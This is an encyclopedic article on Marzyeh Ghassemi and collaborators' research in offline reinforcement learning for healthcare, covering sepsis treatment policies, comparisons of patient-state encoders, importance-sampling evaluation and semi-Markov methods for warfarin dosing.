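# Marzyeh Ghassemi's work on patient-state representation and evaluation in healthcare reinforcement learning

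## Learning treatment policies from hospital records

Marzyeh Ghassemi is a computer scientist who works on machine learning for healthcare. MIT lists her as an associate professor in electrical engineering and computer science and in its Institute for Medical Engineering & Science. She heads the Healthy Machine Learning group there. Jarvis (2024) wrote in *Improving health, one machine learning system at a time* that the group studies how to make machine learning more robust and then use it to improve safety and equity in health. Ghassemi wrote her papers on treatment policies with co-authors. Aniruddh Raghu was first author of two sepsis papers in 2017, and Taylor Killian and Mehdi Fatemi were her main collaborators on several later papers.

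These papers treat medical care as a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the situation in which the next is made. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning for such sequences. Usually, a program tries actions, observes the results and adjusts. This works for video games but would be unacceptable with patients, since many of the early actions would be bad treatments. In offline reinforcement learning, the program instead learns a policy from a fixed set of past records, in which clinicians made all the choices. A policy is a rule that gives, for each patient state, the treatment to choose or the probability of each treatment.

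Reinforcement learning uses the outcomes of treatment as well as clinicians' choices, so in principle it can find a better policy than the one that produced the data. Training a model only to copy clinicians relies on their choices being right, and for many illnesses nobody knows the right treatment.

### The sepsis task

Much of this research uses sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure, as its single test case. Besides antibiotics, clinicians give septic patients intravenous fluids to restore blood volume and vasopressors to constrict the blood vessels and raise blood pressure. In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (May 2017), Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, with Ghassemi as last author, noted that there is no agreement on when to give either treatment or how much to give.

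The records come from MIMIC-III, a public database that Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) described in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*. It covers 38,597 adults treated in the critical care units of one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, with an average of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements per admission. Raghu and colleagues selected 17,898 patients with sepsis, took their records from 24 hours before onset to 48 hours after, and divided them into 4-hour windows, which gives each patient at most 18 decision points.

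The state $s_t$ is a list of numbers describing the patient in window $t$. In the May 2017 paper, it had 47 entries, including age, blood pressure, lactate and the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure. When a window held several readings of the same variable, the researchers used their mean or sum.

The action $a_t$ is one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. Level 0 means none was given, and levels 1 to 4 are the quartiles of the doses that clinicians gave. These levels are coarse. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018), which used the same kind of grid, the top fluid level covered everything above 530 millilitres in four hours, so 600 millilitres and two litres counted as the same treatment.

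The reward $r_t$ measures how well the patient did. In the May paper it was +15 at the end if the patient survived, −15 if the patient died, and zero at every earlier step. A second paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, November 2017), added small rewards at the intermediate steps. Each additional SOFA point reduced the reward by 0.125, and a rise in lactate reduced it by up to 2. If a patient's SOFA score went from 6 to 8 while lactate rose by one unit, the reward for that step would be about −1.8, which is small compared with the final reward of ±15.

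Adding up the rewards from step $t$ onwards gives the return, $R_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{t'-t} r_{t'}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for slightly less. Komorowski and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99 and the final reward to ±100, so survival 17 steps ahead was worth about 84. The Q-value of a treatment is the return to expect from giving it now and following policy $\pi$ afterwards:

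$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\right]$$

Q-learning, the method underneath most of these papers, estimates the Q-values of the best possible policy one recorded step at a time. Given a state $s$, the treatment $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, it moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

which is the immediate reward plus the value of the best-looking treatment in the next state. When the only reward comes at the end, the news of who lived and who died works its way back through the record step by step. The learned policy then picks the treatment with the highest Q-value in each state.

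### What a snapshot leaves out

The scheme assumes that the state contains everything about the patient that is relevant to what happens next, but a row of recent measurements does not. Two patients might both have a mean blood pressure of 65, but one's has risen from 50 over the past eight hours, while the other's has fallen from 80 despite increasing doses of vasopressors. Their rows could look very similar, though they probably need different treatment.

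The record holds only noisy, incomplete observations of the patient's real condition, a problem researchers call partial observability. Data processing makes this worse. Komorowski and colleagues carried old measurements forward for a limited time when new ones were missing, and filled the remaining gaps with values from similar records. Some of the numbers treated as current in a state are therefore hours old, and others are estimates.

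In *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Killian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reduced the first and last raw observations of septic patients to a few dimensions and plotted them. Survivors and non-survivors did not separate. This is only suggestive, because reducing the measurements to so few dimensions discards most of their information.

The natural remedy is to build the state from the patient's history. If $O_t$ is the observation and $A_t$ the treatment at step $t$, an encoder $\psi$ turns the whole record so far into a state representation,

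$$\hat{S}_t = \psi(O_0, \dots, O_t,\ A_0, \dots, A_{t-1})$$

and the policy chooses a treatment from $\hat{S}_t$. Past treatments belong in there too, because a normal blood pressure means one thing in a patient on high-dose vasopressors and another in a patient on none. There are many ways to build $\psi$, and Killian and colleagues compared seven. None of this touches the fixed 4-hour step, which is bearable in intensive care, where someone is always measuring something, but fits badly where the time between decisions varies from days to weeks.

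### Treatments that clinicians rarely gave

Past records also don't include every treatment for every kind of patient state, but the maximum in the Q-learning target runs over all 25 treatments. For treatments that no clinician gave to any patient in a similar state, a neural network extrapolates a Q-value, which can be badly wrong. Taking the maximum makes this worse because it favours the treatment whose value is most overestimated, and the inflated value then enters the target for the previous step.

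Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this problem extrapolation error. In one experiment with a simulated hopping robot, they trained two copies of the same algorithm on identical data. One copy generated the data by controlling the robot, while the other only learned from the data. The second did much worse in every trial. When they gave the algorithm only an expert's data, it soon moved to actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged. A program that can act will eventually correct such a mistake by trying the overrated action and getting a worse result than it estimated, but a program limited to a fixed set of records can't test the action.

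Their answer was batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which considers only actions that were reasonably likely in the data. The original version was for continuous actions such as motor forces. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, gave the simpler form that suits a list of 25 treatments. One model, $G(a \mid s)$, learns how likely clinicians were to give each treatment in each state. The policy then takes the highest Q-value among the treatments that pass a threshold $\tau$:

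$$\pi(s) = \underset{a\,:\; G(a\mid s)\,/\,\max_{\hat a} G(\hat a\mid s)\; >\; \tau}{\arg\max}\; Q(s,a)$$

Suppose that in some state clinicians gave fluids alone with probability 0.50, fluids with a little vasopressor with probability 0.20, and a high dose of vasopressor with probability 0.10, with the rest spread thinly over other treatments. Divided by the probability of the most common choice, these become 1, 0.4 and 0.2. At a threshold of 0.3, which Killian and colleagues used throughout, the policy can choose either of the first two but not the high dose, however high its Q-value. The same mask applies to the maximum in the training target, so an inflated value for a rare treatment can't raise the value estimates of earlier states. The threshold ranges from 0, which gives ordinary Q-learning, to 1, which always selects the clinicians' most common treatment.

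BCQ is cautious, and Fujimoto and colleagues likened it to robust imitation. On Atari games, with 10 million recorded steps from a partly trained player, they found that it beat the other offline algorithms they tested and matched or exceeded the recorded player with its random moves removed. Batch-constrained Q-learning has been proven to do at least as well as the policy behind the data, but the proof applies to a finite environment where each action has one certain result, and patients don't meet those conditions. The mask also depends on the state representation, because $s$ is the only information $G$ receives about the patient. If the representation groups together two kinds of patient who need different care, a treatment that is routine for one kind will look acceptable for both.

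### Valuing a policy from other people's decisions

Once there is a policy, someone has to say whether it is any good, again without giving it to patients. The standard approach looks for past patients whom clinicians happened to treat as the policy would have. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) likens it to sub-sampling the records that match the policy's recommendations. In practice the match is a matter of degree, and each patient $n$ gets a weight:

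$$w_n = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy, the treatment probabilities of the clinicians who produced the data. A weight above 1 means that the new policy was more likely than the clinicians to give the whole recorded sequence of treatments. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) is the weighted average of the returns $R_n$:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{\sum_n w_n R_n}{\sum_n w_n}$$

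Suppose three patients have returns of 1, 0 and 0. At each of three steps, the policy gives the first patient's recorded treatment a probability of 0.8, and clinicians gave it 0.4. The ratio is 2 each time, so the first patient's weight is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The other two patients each have a weight of 1. WIS is then (8 × 1 + 0 + 0) / (8 + 1 + 1) = 0.8, while the plain average of the returns is 0.33. Basic importance sampling divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights, which would give 8/3, or about 2.67, for a policy whose return can't be higher than 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights avoids this but introduces some bias when there are few patients, and the estimate of 0.8 depends on the survival of one person.

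The database records which treatment a patient received but not how likely that treatment was, so $\pi_b$ must be estimated. Killian and colleagues did this by training a small neural network to predict the clinicians' choices. Another problem is that if the learned policy always chooses a single treatment, a patient's weight becomes zero as soon as the clinician chooses a different one. Komorowski and colleagues avoided this by having their policy choose its preferred treatment 99% of the time and dividing the remaining 1% among the others.

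### The sepsis papers of 2017 and 2018

In the May 2017 paper, Raghu and colleagues used the latest 4-hour window as the state. One version fed its 47 numbers straight into the Q-network, and the other first compressed them with an autoencoder, a network that learns a shorter description from which it can rebuild its input. They estimated each policy's return with another off-policy method and converted it into a death rate using the observed link between return and mortality. The estimated death rates were 13.9% for the physicians, 12.8% for the policy on raw numbers and 11.2% for the policy on compressed ones. The abstract gives a reduction of up to 3.6 percentage points, which is the gap between the top of the physicians' error range and the bottom of the best policy's. The central estimates are 2.7 points apart. The November paper kept the latest window, added the time step as a 48th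 number, and included a warning that its value estimates might not be reliable.

For the "AI Clinician," Komorowski and colleagues sorted the 4-hour windows of 17,083 admissions into 750 clusters of similar measurements and used the cluster number as the state. With so few states, they could count how often each treatment led from one cluster to another and solve for the best policy directly. They ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times, a safeguard similar to BCQ's but rougher. On a second database of 79,073 admissions, the median value estimated by WIS was 56.9 for the clinicians' policy and 84.5 for the learned policy, on a scale from −100 to 100. The learned policy would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% in the actual records.

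Both groups also reported that mortality was generally lowest where the clinicians' doses were close to the recommended ones. This supports the recommendations less than it seems to, because patients who get unusual doses are often already the sickest.

A cluster number, like a row of measurements, carries no information about earlier time steps. The AI Clinician's developers knew that their data showed only part of the patient's condition. They used statistical criteria to choose the number of clusters and confirmed that the time patients spent in a cluster fitted a memoryless process. These checks tested whether the clusters were usable, but not whether a different kind of state would have led to a better policy. Killian and colleagues wrote that most earlier work had built its states from unprocessed observations. A few sepsis papers had used recurrent networks, which carry information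 forward from earlier steps, but did not analyze or justify the representation they chose. Comparing published results could not settle the question either, because the papers also differed in their algorithms, rewards and outcomes. For instance, Raghu's group counted deaths in hospital, while the AI Clinician learned from deaths within 90 days.

The papers' own results suggested that the choice of state representation mattered. When Komorowski and colleagues kept their policy fixed and re-estimated the clinicians' behaviour with 500 different clusterings, the learned policy was clearly better in only 66.4% of cases. In the May 2017 results, the policy learned on raw numbers had an estimated death rate 1.1 points lower than the physicians' policy, and using compressed numbers lowered it by a further 1.6 points. Both versions used the same four hours of data, so the comparison couldn't show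 what a patient's earlier history would add.

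## Comparing seven ways to represent a patient's state

Killian and colleagues, with Ghassemi as last author, tried to isolate the effect of the state representation. They changed the encoder and kept the patients, the 25 treatments, the learning algorithm and the evaluation method the same.

The researchers used the AI Clinician's published code to build a cohort of 19,418 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III. Just over 9% of these patients died within 48 hours of their last observation. Each 4-hour observation included 33 measurements that change over time, such as heart rate, lactate and creatinine. Some runs added five features about the patient's context: age, gender, weight, ventilation status and whether this was a readmission. The researchers used 70% of the patients for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and trained each encoder from five random starting points.

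Training had two stages. In the first, the encoder compressed the patient's history into a state $\hat{S}_t$, and a second network, the decoder $\phi$, used that state and the current treatment to predict the next observation:

$$\hat{O}_{t+1} = \phi(\hat{S}_t, A_t)$$

Both networks learned by reducing the mean squared error of this prediction. The forecast was meant only to make the encoder keep information from the history that is relevant to the patient's next four hours. In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder, used it to convert the training records into states, and ran BCQ on those states for 200,000 iterations. They then estimated each policy's value with WIS.

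### The seven encoders

The plain autoencoder was the control. It takes the current observation and the previous treatment as input and carries nothing over from earlier steps. The basic recurrent neural network (RNN) replaces one of the autoencoder's ordinary layers with a recurrent layer, which combines each new input with its own previous output.

Approximate Information State (AIS), which Subramanian and Mahajan introduced in 2019, uses nearly the same network as the RNN but has a theory behind it, in which a compressed history is good enough if it predicts the next reward and observation almost as well as the full history would. The smaller the prediction errors, the less a policy can lose by relying on the compressed history. The AIS encoder takes the previous treatment and the decoder takes the current one, so the state doesn't contain the treatment the policy has to choose. Killian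 and colleagues trained AIS to predict only observations, which leaves out the theory's requirement about rewards. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) used AIS with an extra decoder that reconstructs the current observation.

The Decoupled Dynamics Module forecasts the next observation in encoded form and uses this forecast as the state. The module must also infer which treatment was given between two successive observations. The Deep Signature Transform treats the record as a path and computes statistics of the path's shape, which a recurrent network then turns into a state. In the ODE-RNN, the state changes continuously between observations according to a learned differential equation and jumps when a new observation arrives.

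The Neural Controlled Differential Equation (Neural CDE) has no jumps. It first fits a smooth curve $X(t)$, a cubic spline, through the patient's observations. The state $h$ then responds continuously to movements in that curve:

$$h(t) = h(t_0) + \int_{t_0}^{t} f_\theta(h(s))\, dX(s)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is a neural network that determines how far each part of the state moves when a given measurement changes. A steep fall in blood pressure therefore moves the state further than a slight one, and how far it moves can also depend on the patient's current state. The starting value $h(t_0)$ is a linear function of the first observation. Because the curve has a value at every moment, the observations don't have to be evenly spaced.

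Both differential-equation models suit irregular records with gaps, but this advantage went largely unused because the shared preprocessing had already filled the gaps and sorted the measurements into 4-hour windows. Killian and colleagues say they gave the ODE-RNN imputed, time-binned data.

### Prediction errors and policies

The table gives each encoder's lowest prediction error, the state size that achieved it, and how the encoder's best policy compared with the autoencoder's.

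| Encoder | Uses earlier steps | Best prediction error | State size | Policy value by WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled Dynamics Module | Yes | 0.4654 ± 0.002 | 128 | Below autoencoder |
| RNN | Yes | 0.4658 ± 0.002 | 64 | Above autoencoder |
| AIS | Yes | 0.4679 ± 0.004 | 64 | Above autoencoder |
| ODE-RNN | Yes | 0.4698 ± 0.003 | 32 | Below autoencoder |
| Autoencoder | No | 0.4804 ± 0.001 | 64 | – |
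| Neural CDE | Yes | 0.4887 ± 0.019 | 32 | Far above all others |
| Deep Signature Transform | Yes | 0.5863 ± 0.013 | 64 | Below autoencoder |

The researchers rescaled every measurement to the same variance, so a model that always guessed the average would have an error of about 1. Most encoders roughly halved that error. History helped only a little, since the RNN's error was 3% lower than the autoencoder's. One reason may be that preprocessing filled in each missing value with the previous one, so the latest window was enough to predict it.

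Killian and colleagues tried state sizes from 4 to 256. Errors levelled off near 64 and then rose, so larger states were not more informative for this task. Adding the five context features generally reduced the error, and every encoder except the Deep Signature Transform performed best with them.

Better predictions did not reliably lead to better policies. The Neural CDE had the second-worst predictions but produced the best policy by a wide margin. The Decoupled Dynamics Module predicted best, but its policy was worse than the autoencoder's, even though the autoencoder has no memory. Either prediction error is a poor guide to the value of a policy, or the WIS ranking of the policies is inaccurate.

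Prediction error can be misleading here because it is an average over 33 measurements, most of which probably matter little to the choice between fluids and vasopressors. If an encoder lost all information about lactate but predicted everything else as well as before, its average error would rise by about 0.016, roughly the gap between the best predictor and the autoencoder. An encoder could therefore score only slightly worse while missing something crucial, or score slightly better because it forecasts sodium well. The differences among the top four are also within the reported spread, as is the difference between the Neural CDE and the autoencoder.

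The Decoupled Dynamics Module's policy may also have been worse because the module's state is a forecast that already depends on the treatment given, not a summary of the patient before treatment. Killian and colleagues didn't test this. They suggested more generally that the three weak encoders had failed to capture enough information, possibly because of limits in the dataset.

The WIS estimates are also open to doubt. The test set had about 2,900 patients, of whom roughly 270 died, and reweighting can make the result depend on a small fraction of the patients. The study did not report an effective sample size, which would indicate how small that fraction was. The network that estimated the clinicians' treatment probabilities used only the current observation, while most of the policies used an encoded history. If clinicians also respond to a patient's history, those probabilities are wrong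 in ways that could favour one encoder over another.

The scores also don't show that any policy beat the clinicians. Khakharova, Sakizloglou and Lambers (2025), in *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, put the Neural CDE's 2020 score at about 0.78, on a scale where survival counts as +1 and death as −1. With 9% mortality, the clinicians' average return is about 0.82 before discounting. Discounting would lower that figure, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

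### Later evidence on prediction and policy value

Khakharova and colleagues found the same mismatch with new encoders. They reused the 2020 pipeline but represented each stay as a graph, with one node for the patient, one node for each time step, and treatments on the links between time steps. They compared two graph networks, GraphSAGE and GATv2, with the 2020 autoencoder. GATv2 predicted the next observation best but led to the worst policy, with a WIS just above 0.5, compared with 0.68 for the autoencoder and 0.75 for GraphSAGE.

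Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) report less clear results in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*. Their SepsisAgent is a language model that tries out treatments on a learned model of the patient before recommending one. They trained an agent with each of four patient models. The Transformer model predicted best on every measure, and the agent trained with it scored highest by WIS and by a doubly robust estimate, which combines reweighting with estimated Q-values. The same agent came last by a third estimate, a form of WIS that reweights each decision separately. The agent trained with an LSTM model came last on the first two estimates and first on the third. The evidence about state representations is indirect because these models simulate patients and don't supply the policy's state, but it shows that the choice of estimator can reverse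 a ranking.

In *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026) compared seven methods for incomplete, irregular records on MIMIC-III. The methods ranked in the same order on prediction and estimated policy value. From the worst method to the best, accuracy at predicting later death in hospital rose from 0.833 to 0.886 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and estimated policy value rose from 0.483 to 0.679.

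This contradicts the 2020 result less directly than it may seem to. Liang and colleagues predicted death rather than the next set of measurements, and death is much closer to what the reward measures. They also estimated policy value with fitted Q-evaluation, which learns the policy's Q-values from the records without reweighting patients. Their two best methods differed from the rest in more than the encoder. Prediction is plausibly a useful guide when its target is close to the reward, but nobody has shown this by changing only the target.

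### Does a patient's history help?

Killian and colleagues concluded that recurrent encoders produce better state representations when observations are partial. However, of their six sequential encoders, three gave worse policies than the autoencoder and three gave better ones.

The fairest comparison in the study is between AIS and the autoencoder. Their networks match except that AIS has a recurrent layer, and both used the same encoder and policy learning rates and 600 rounds of training. AIS produced the better policy. This is better evidence that history helps than the Neural CDE's much larger advantage, because the Neural CDE's setup also differed in several other ways.

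Its policy used a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate used for every other encoder's best policy. The researchers tuned the rate for each encoder, but they scored the policies on the test set every 500 iterations, or 400 times per run, and they describe no separate patients for choosing the policy settings. Choosing settings by test-set scores tends to inflate the best score. The encoders also differed in size and training. The largest Neural CDE had 1.78 million parameters, compared with 76,000 for the largest autoencoder. According to the main text, all models trained for the same number of epochs (passes through the data), but the appendix lists 600 for the autoencoder, 200 for the Neural CDE, 100 for the ODE-RNN and 50 for the Deep Signature Transform.

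The Neural CDE's spline may also have leaked information from later in a patient's stay into the state, which no bedside system would have. A standard cubic spline fitted to a whole stay depends on later points as well as earlier ones. Killian and colleagues computed the spline coefficients in advance but did not make clear whether the curve up to a given step depended on later measurements. They had rejected a related model, the latent ODE, because of this kind of leak.

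The cut-off at 200,000 iterations may have mattered as well. Khakharova and colleagues reproduced the autoencoder's learning curve up to that point, then continued to one million iterations. GraphSAGE began to improve steadily only after about 375,000 iterations but eventually overtook the autoencoder, so the 2020 cut-off would have made it look like a failure. Some of the encoders that did poorly in 2020 might also have needed more training. Both graph networks received the patient's full history, but only one beat the autoencoder. Access to history seems to help some encoders, but the encoder's design matters at least as much.

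### Severity scores

Killian and colleagues also tried to make the states more clinically meaningful. Doctors summarize how ill a patient is with scores such as SOFA, SAPS II and OASIS, which are calculated from measurements and other patient data. The researchers changed the training objective to reward correlation between the state and these scores:

$$\text{training loss} = \text{prediction error} - \lambda\,(\rho_{\text{SOFA}} + \rho_{\text{SAPS II}} + \rho_{\text{OASIS}})$$

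Each $\rho$ is the correlation between the state and one of the scores, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the correlations get. Average correlations rose from about 0 to between 0.31 and 0.67. When the researchers plotted the states in a few dimensions, survivors and non-survivors separated better for most encoders. But prediction got slightly worse, and noticeably worse for the Decoupled Dynamics Module and the Deep Signature Transform, and the policies showed no advantage.

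The near-zero correlations may not justify Killian and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary training failed to capture severity. If the average runs over all the numbers in a state, positive and negative correlations can cancel out even when severity is easy to recover from the state as a whole. SOFA depends on quantities such as creatinine, bilirubin and platelets, which the encoder already needed for its predictions. This could explain why adding the scores to the training objective helped so little.

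Gao (2025), in *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, disputed the finding for the Neural CDE, arguing that the 2020 study had trained this encoder for a fixed period without checking whether it was stable. Numerical errors in a Neural CDE can make the training and validation losses rise together, whereas in ordinary overfitting only the validation loss rises. Gao therefore stopped training once the loss was low and steady and the state correlated well with the severity scores. On the same cohort, the resulting policy had a WIS of 0.92 with the severity term and 0.64 without it. An encoder trained for too long gave a WIS of almost exactly zero.

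If 0.92 were accurate and undiscounted, it would mean a death rate of about 4% instead of 9%. There are several reasons to doubt that score. Gao chose the settings by WIS and reported WIS on the validation patients, and the listed ranges allow more than 18,000 combinations. The version without the severity term scored well below the 0.78 that Killian and colleagues obtained without it, so part of the apparent gain comes from a weak baseline. The stopping rule also required a high correlation with severity, which would be hard to reach with an encoder trained without that term.

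Stability doesn't fully account for Gao's results either. Limiting the size of training updates gave a slightly longer stable stretch than the baseline, but WIS fell to 0.65. A value of almost zero is also strange for a weighted average of +1s and −1s, because the total weight on survivors would have to nearly equal the total weight on patients who died. It looks more like a failure of the weights than a measure of bad treatment, and Gao called it a failure of value estimation. Gao also acknowledged that the variance of WIS is highly sensitive to the BCQ threshold and that the study did not address this. Gao's experiment therefore casts doubt on the 2020 conclusion about severity scores for the Neural CDE but doesn't overturn it.

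### Context, missing data and clinical notes

The gain from "demographic" features may not come from demographics, because the features include ventilation status and readmission, which describe a patient's illness and care. The 2020 comparison added all five features together, so it can't show whether age and gender helped. Killian and colleagues found that these features raised the states' correlations with SAPS II and OASIS, and concluded that severity scores are strongly entangled with demographics. Part of this link is expected, since both scores include age. The correlations with SOFA, which doesn't include age, barely changed.

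A state that includes age or gender could lead a policy to treat two otherwise similar patients differently, and past records may reflect unequal care. Killian and colleagues left this fairness question open and proposed measuring any such harm in later work. They also wanted to know whether the states track a patient's improvement or decline, or only hold information useful for predicting the next observation.

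They also proposed marking missing values in the encoder's input. Doctors order more tests when they are worried, so the pattern of testing carries information that imputation erases. Liang and colleagues built this pattern into their encoder, which uses the time since each measurement, how often staff took it, and when they wrote notes. With measurements alone, the policy's estimated value on MIMIC-III was 0.574, compared with 0.528 for clinicians. Adding nursing notes raised it to 0.624, and adding all the available text raised it to 0.679. The five sequence models they compared it with, which were more standard, scored between 0.483 and 0.523, below the clinicians. Liang and colleagues also reported gains over clinicians on MIMIC-IV, a newer database, and on eICU, which covers many hospitals, whereas the 2020 study used data from only one.

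Clinicians often copy old notes forward, so adding more text doesn't necessarily improve the state. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (Weng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of separating repeated from new information for choosing ventilator settings, with the patients, treatments, rewards and learning algorithm held fixed. One method compares each note with earlier ones sentence by sentence and encodes the repeated and new sentences separately. The other encodes the notes first, then separates the part of each note that recent notes already account for. Policies learned from these states had higher estimated values than policies learned from measurements alone or measurements with raw notes. The advantage appeared across several kinds of estimate, including WIS and fitted Q-evaluation, which makes it less likely to be an artifact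 of one estimator.

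## Modelling treatment decisions made at irregular times

Warfarin slows blood clotting, and doctors prescribe it to people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, to lower their risk of stroke. The right dose differs between patients and changes over time, so patients return to a clinic for blood tests of their International Normalized Ratio (INR), a measure of how slowly their blood clots. The target range is 2 to 3, because clots become more likely below it and bleeding above it. A clinician can change the dose at each visit, and the patient then takes that dose until the next visit.

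*Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022, with Ghassemi as last author) used warfarin to study treatment decisions made at irregular times, a problem the sepsis papers had handled with 4-hour windows. In the warfarin data, visits were one day to three months apart, and 23 days apart on average.

### Why fixed steps fit badly

No single step length suits such records. Early in treatment, visits may be a day or two apart, so weekly steps would merge several dose decisions into one. Daily steps keep those decisions separate, but when a patient returns after 30 days, the researcher has to invent measurements and decisions for the 29 days in between.

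Counting each visit as one step avoids the invented days but treats a one-day gap the same as a three-month gap. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedGym* that such a model cannot distinguish the effects of the same treatment, given in the same state, over different lengths of time.

Fatemi and colleagues also tried adding time to the state. They reported that the training loss rose significantly and that learning barely converged, though they gave no figures. They attributed this to the extra variable spreading limited data too thinly. The problem may have been specific to their setup, which used a small network with two layers of 64 units. Later researchers have included time in the state. *medR* (2026) defines the state as the latest observation plus the time since the previous one, and Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, give a sequence model up to 400 past events,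 each with its age in minutes.

Adding the time since the last visit would not have solved the whole problem, because that time doesn't determine how long the next dose will last, and the Q-learning target would still apply one discount per visit.

The state has 56 entries, including the current INR and the four before it, the previous dose, any recent stroke, major bleed or hospital stay, and background such as age, weight and other medicines. The listed features don't include the dates of the earlier tests, so a rise in INR from 2.0 to 2.8 looks the same whether it took three days or two months.

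### Options and the semi-Markov target

Fatemi and colleagues' solution was to change what counts as an action by using options, which are actions kept up over several time steps. They took their definition from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in which an option has three parts: the set of states in which it can start, the policy it follows while it runs, and a function giving the probability that it stops in each state. Opening a door, for example, is an option that includes all the muscle movements from reaching for the knob to letting go of it.

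For warfarin, an option consists of choosing a dose and keeping it every day until the next visit. The seven options are to raise or lower the dose by less than 10%, by 10–20% or by more than 20%, or to leave it unchanged.

A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) is a decision model in which actions, called options, can last for different lengths of time. Time is still divided into equal steps, here days, but the policy selects a new option only when the current one ends. The ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) used in the sepsis papers is the special case where every option lasts one step.

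In place of the ordinary Q-learning target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the semi-Markov target is

$$\rho + \gamma^{k} \max_{o'} Q(s',o'), \qquad \rho = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \gamma^{\,j-1} r_{t+j}$$

Here $k$ is the number of days the option lasted, $s'$ is the state at the next visit, and $o'$ ranges over the options available there. The single reward $r$ becomes $\rho$, the discounted sum of the daily rewards between the two visits. The value of the next state is discounted once for each of the $k$ days.

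In the warfarin study, the reward is 1 for each day a patient's INR is between 2 and 3, and 0 for any other day. Maximizing the total reward therefore comes close to maximizing time in therapeutic range (TTR), the share of time the INR is within that range.

As an illustration, suppose a patient's INR rises in a straight line from 1.7 to 2.7 over 10 days, and $\gamma$ is 0.99 per day. It reaches 2.0 on day 3, so days 3 to 10 each earn a reward of 1:

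$$\rho = 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + \dots + 0.99^9 \approx 7.57, \qquad \gamma^{10} \approx 0.904$$

If the model treated the whole interval as one step, the reward would be 1, because the INR is in range at the second visit, and the discount would be 0.99. This would count eight days in range as one and discount later rewards too little.

The one-step version also rewards the number of visits. Before discounting, a patient who spends 60 days in range earns a total reward of 60 under the semi-Markov scheme, however often the clinic checks. With one step per visit, the same patient earns 2 with monthly visits and 12 with visits every five days. Treatments that tend to lead to frequent visits could therefore look better than they are.

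Q-learning with the semi-Markov target converges to the best values achievable with the given options, under conditions similar to those for ordinary Q-learning. Training a neural network on a fixed set of records does not meet those conditions. A policy that could also change the dose between visits might do better, but it would have no new INR to base the change on.

### SDQN, SDDQN and SBCQ

The same substitution works for almost any offline method that learns Q-values. Each training example becomes $(s, o, \rho, s', k)$, where $s$ is the state at one visit, $o$ is the option chosen, $\rho$ is the accumulated reward, $s'$ is the state at the next visit and $k$ is the number of days between the two visits. Fatemi and colleagues applied this to three existing algorithms and added an S to the front of each algorithm's name.

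A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates Q-values. To keep the training target from shifting at every update, DQN computes it with a second copy of the network, $Q_{\theta'}$, which researchers update only occasionally. SDQN keeps this arrangement and uses the target

$$\rho + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q_{\theta'}(s',o')$$

Because the maximum favours overestimated values, double DQN uses the main network $Q_\theta$ to select the next option and the copy to value it. The semi-Markov version, SDDQN, uses

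$$\rho + \gamma^k\, Q_{\theta'}\!\left(s',\ \arg\max_{o'} Q_\theta(s',o')\right)$$

SBCQ, the semi-Markov form of batch-constrained Q-learning, uses the same target but applies BCQ's mask to the argmax. The model $G$ estimates the probability of each option instead of each single-step action. In all three algorithms, Fatemi and colleagues also clipped the estimated future value to the range of possible returns where that range was known.

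### The grid world

Fatemi and colleagues first tested the algorithms in a simulated maze where they could observe the consequences of each decision. An agent on an 8×8 grid receives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 1 for crossing the third row anywhere except the rightmost column. Each decision moves it forward four squares when it faces down the leftmost column, one in the top row and two elsewhere. They ran the ordinary and semi-Markov versions of all three algorithms with three random seeds and a discount factor of 0.9 per step. The semi-Markov versions learned the best route, while the ordinary ones cut through the penalized row.

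A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose two routes to the goal each take 12 steps, but the penalized route needs 4 decisions and the free one needs 9. An ordinary algorithm that discounts once per decision values the goal at $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$ by the penalized route and $10 \times 0.9^8 = 4.30$ by the free one. This difference is larger than the penalty, so the algorithm chooses the penalized route. Discounting by actual steps makes the goal worth 3.14 by either route, so the algorithm chooses the free one to avoid the penalty. Fatemi and colleagues designed the maze to produce this conflict, so it shows that the error can change a policy, but not how often it would do so in medicine.

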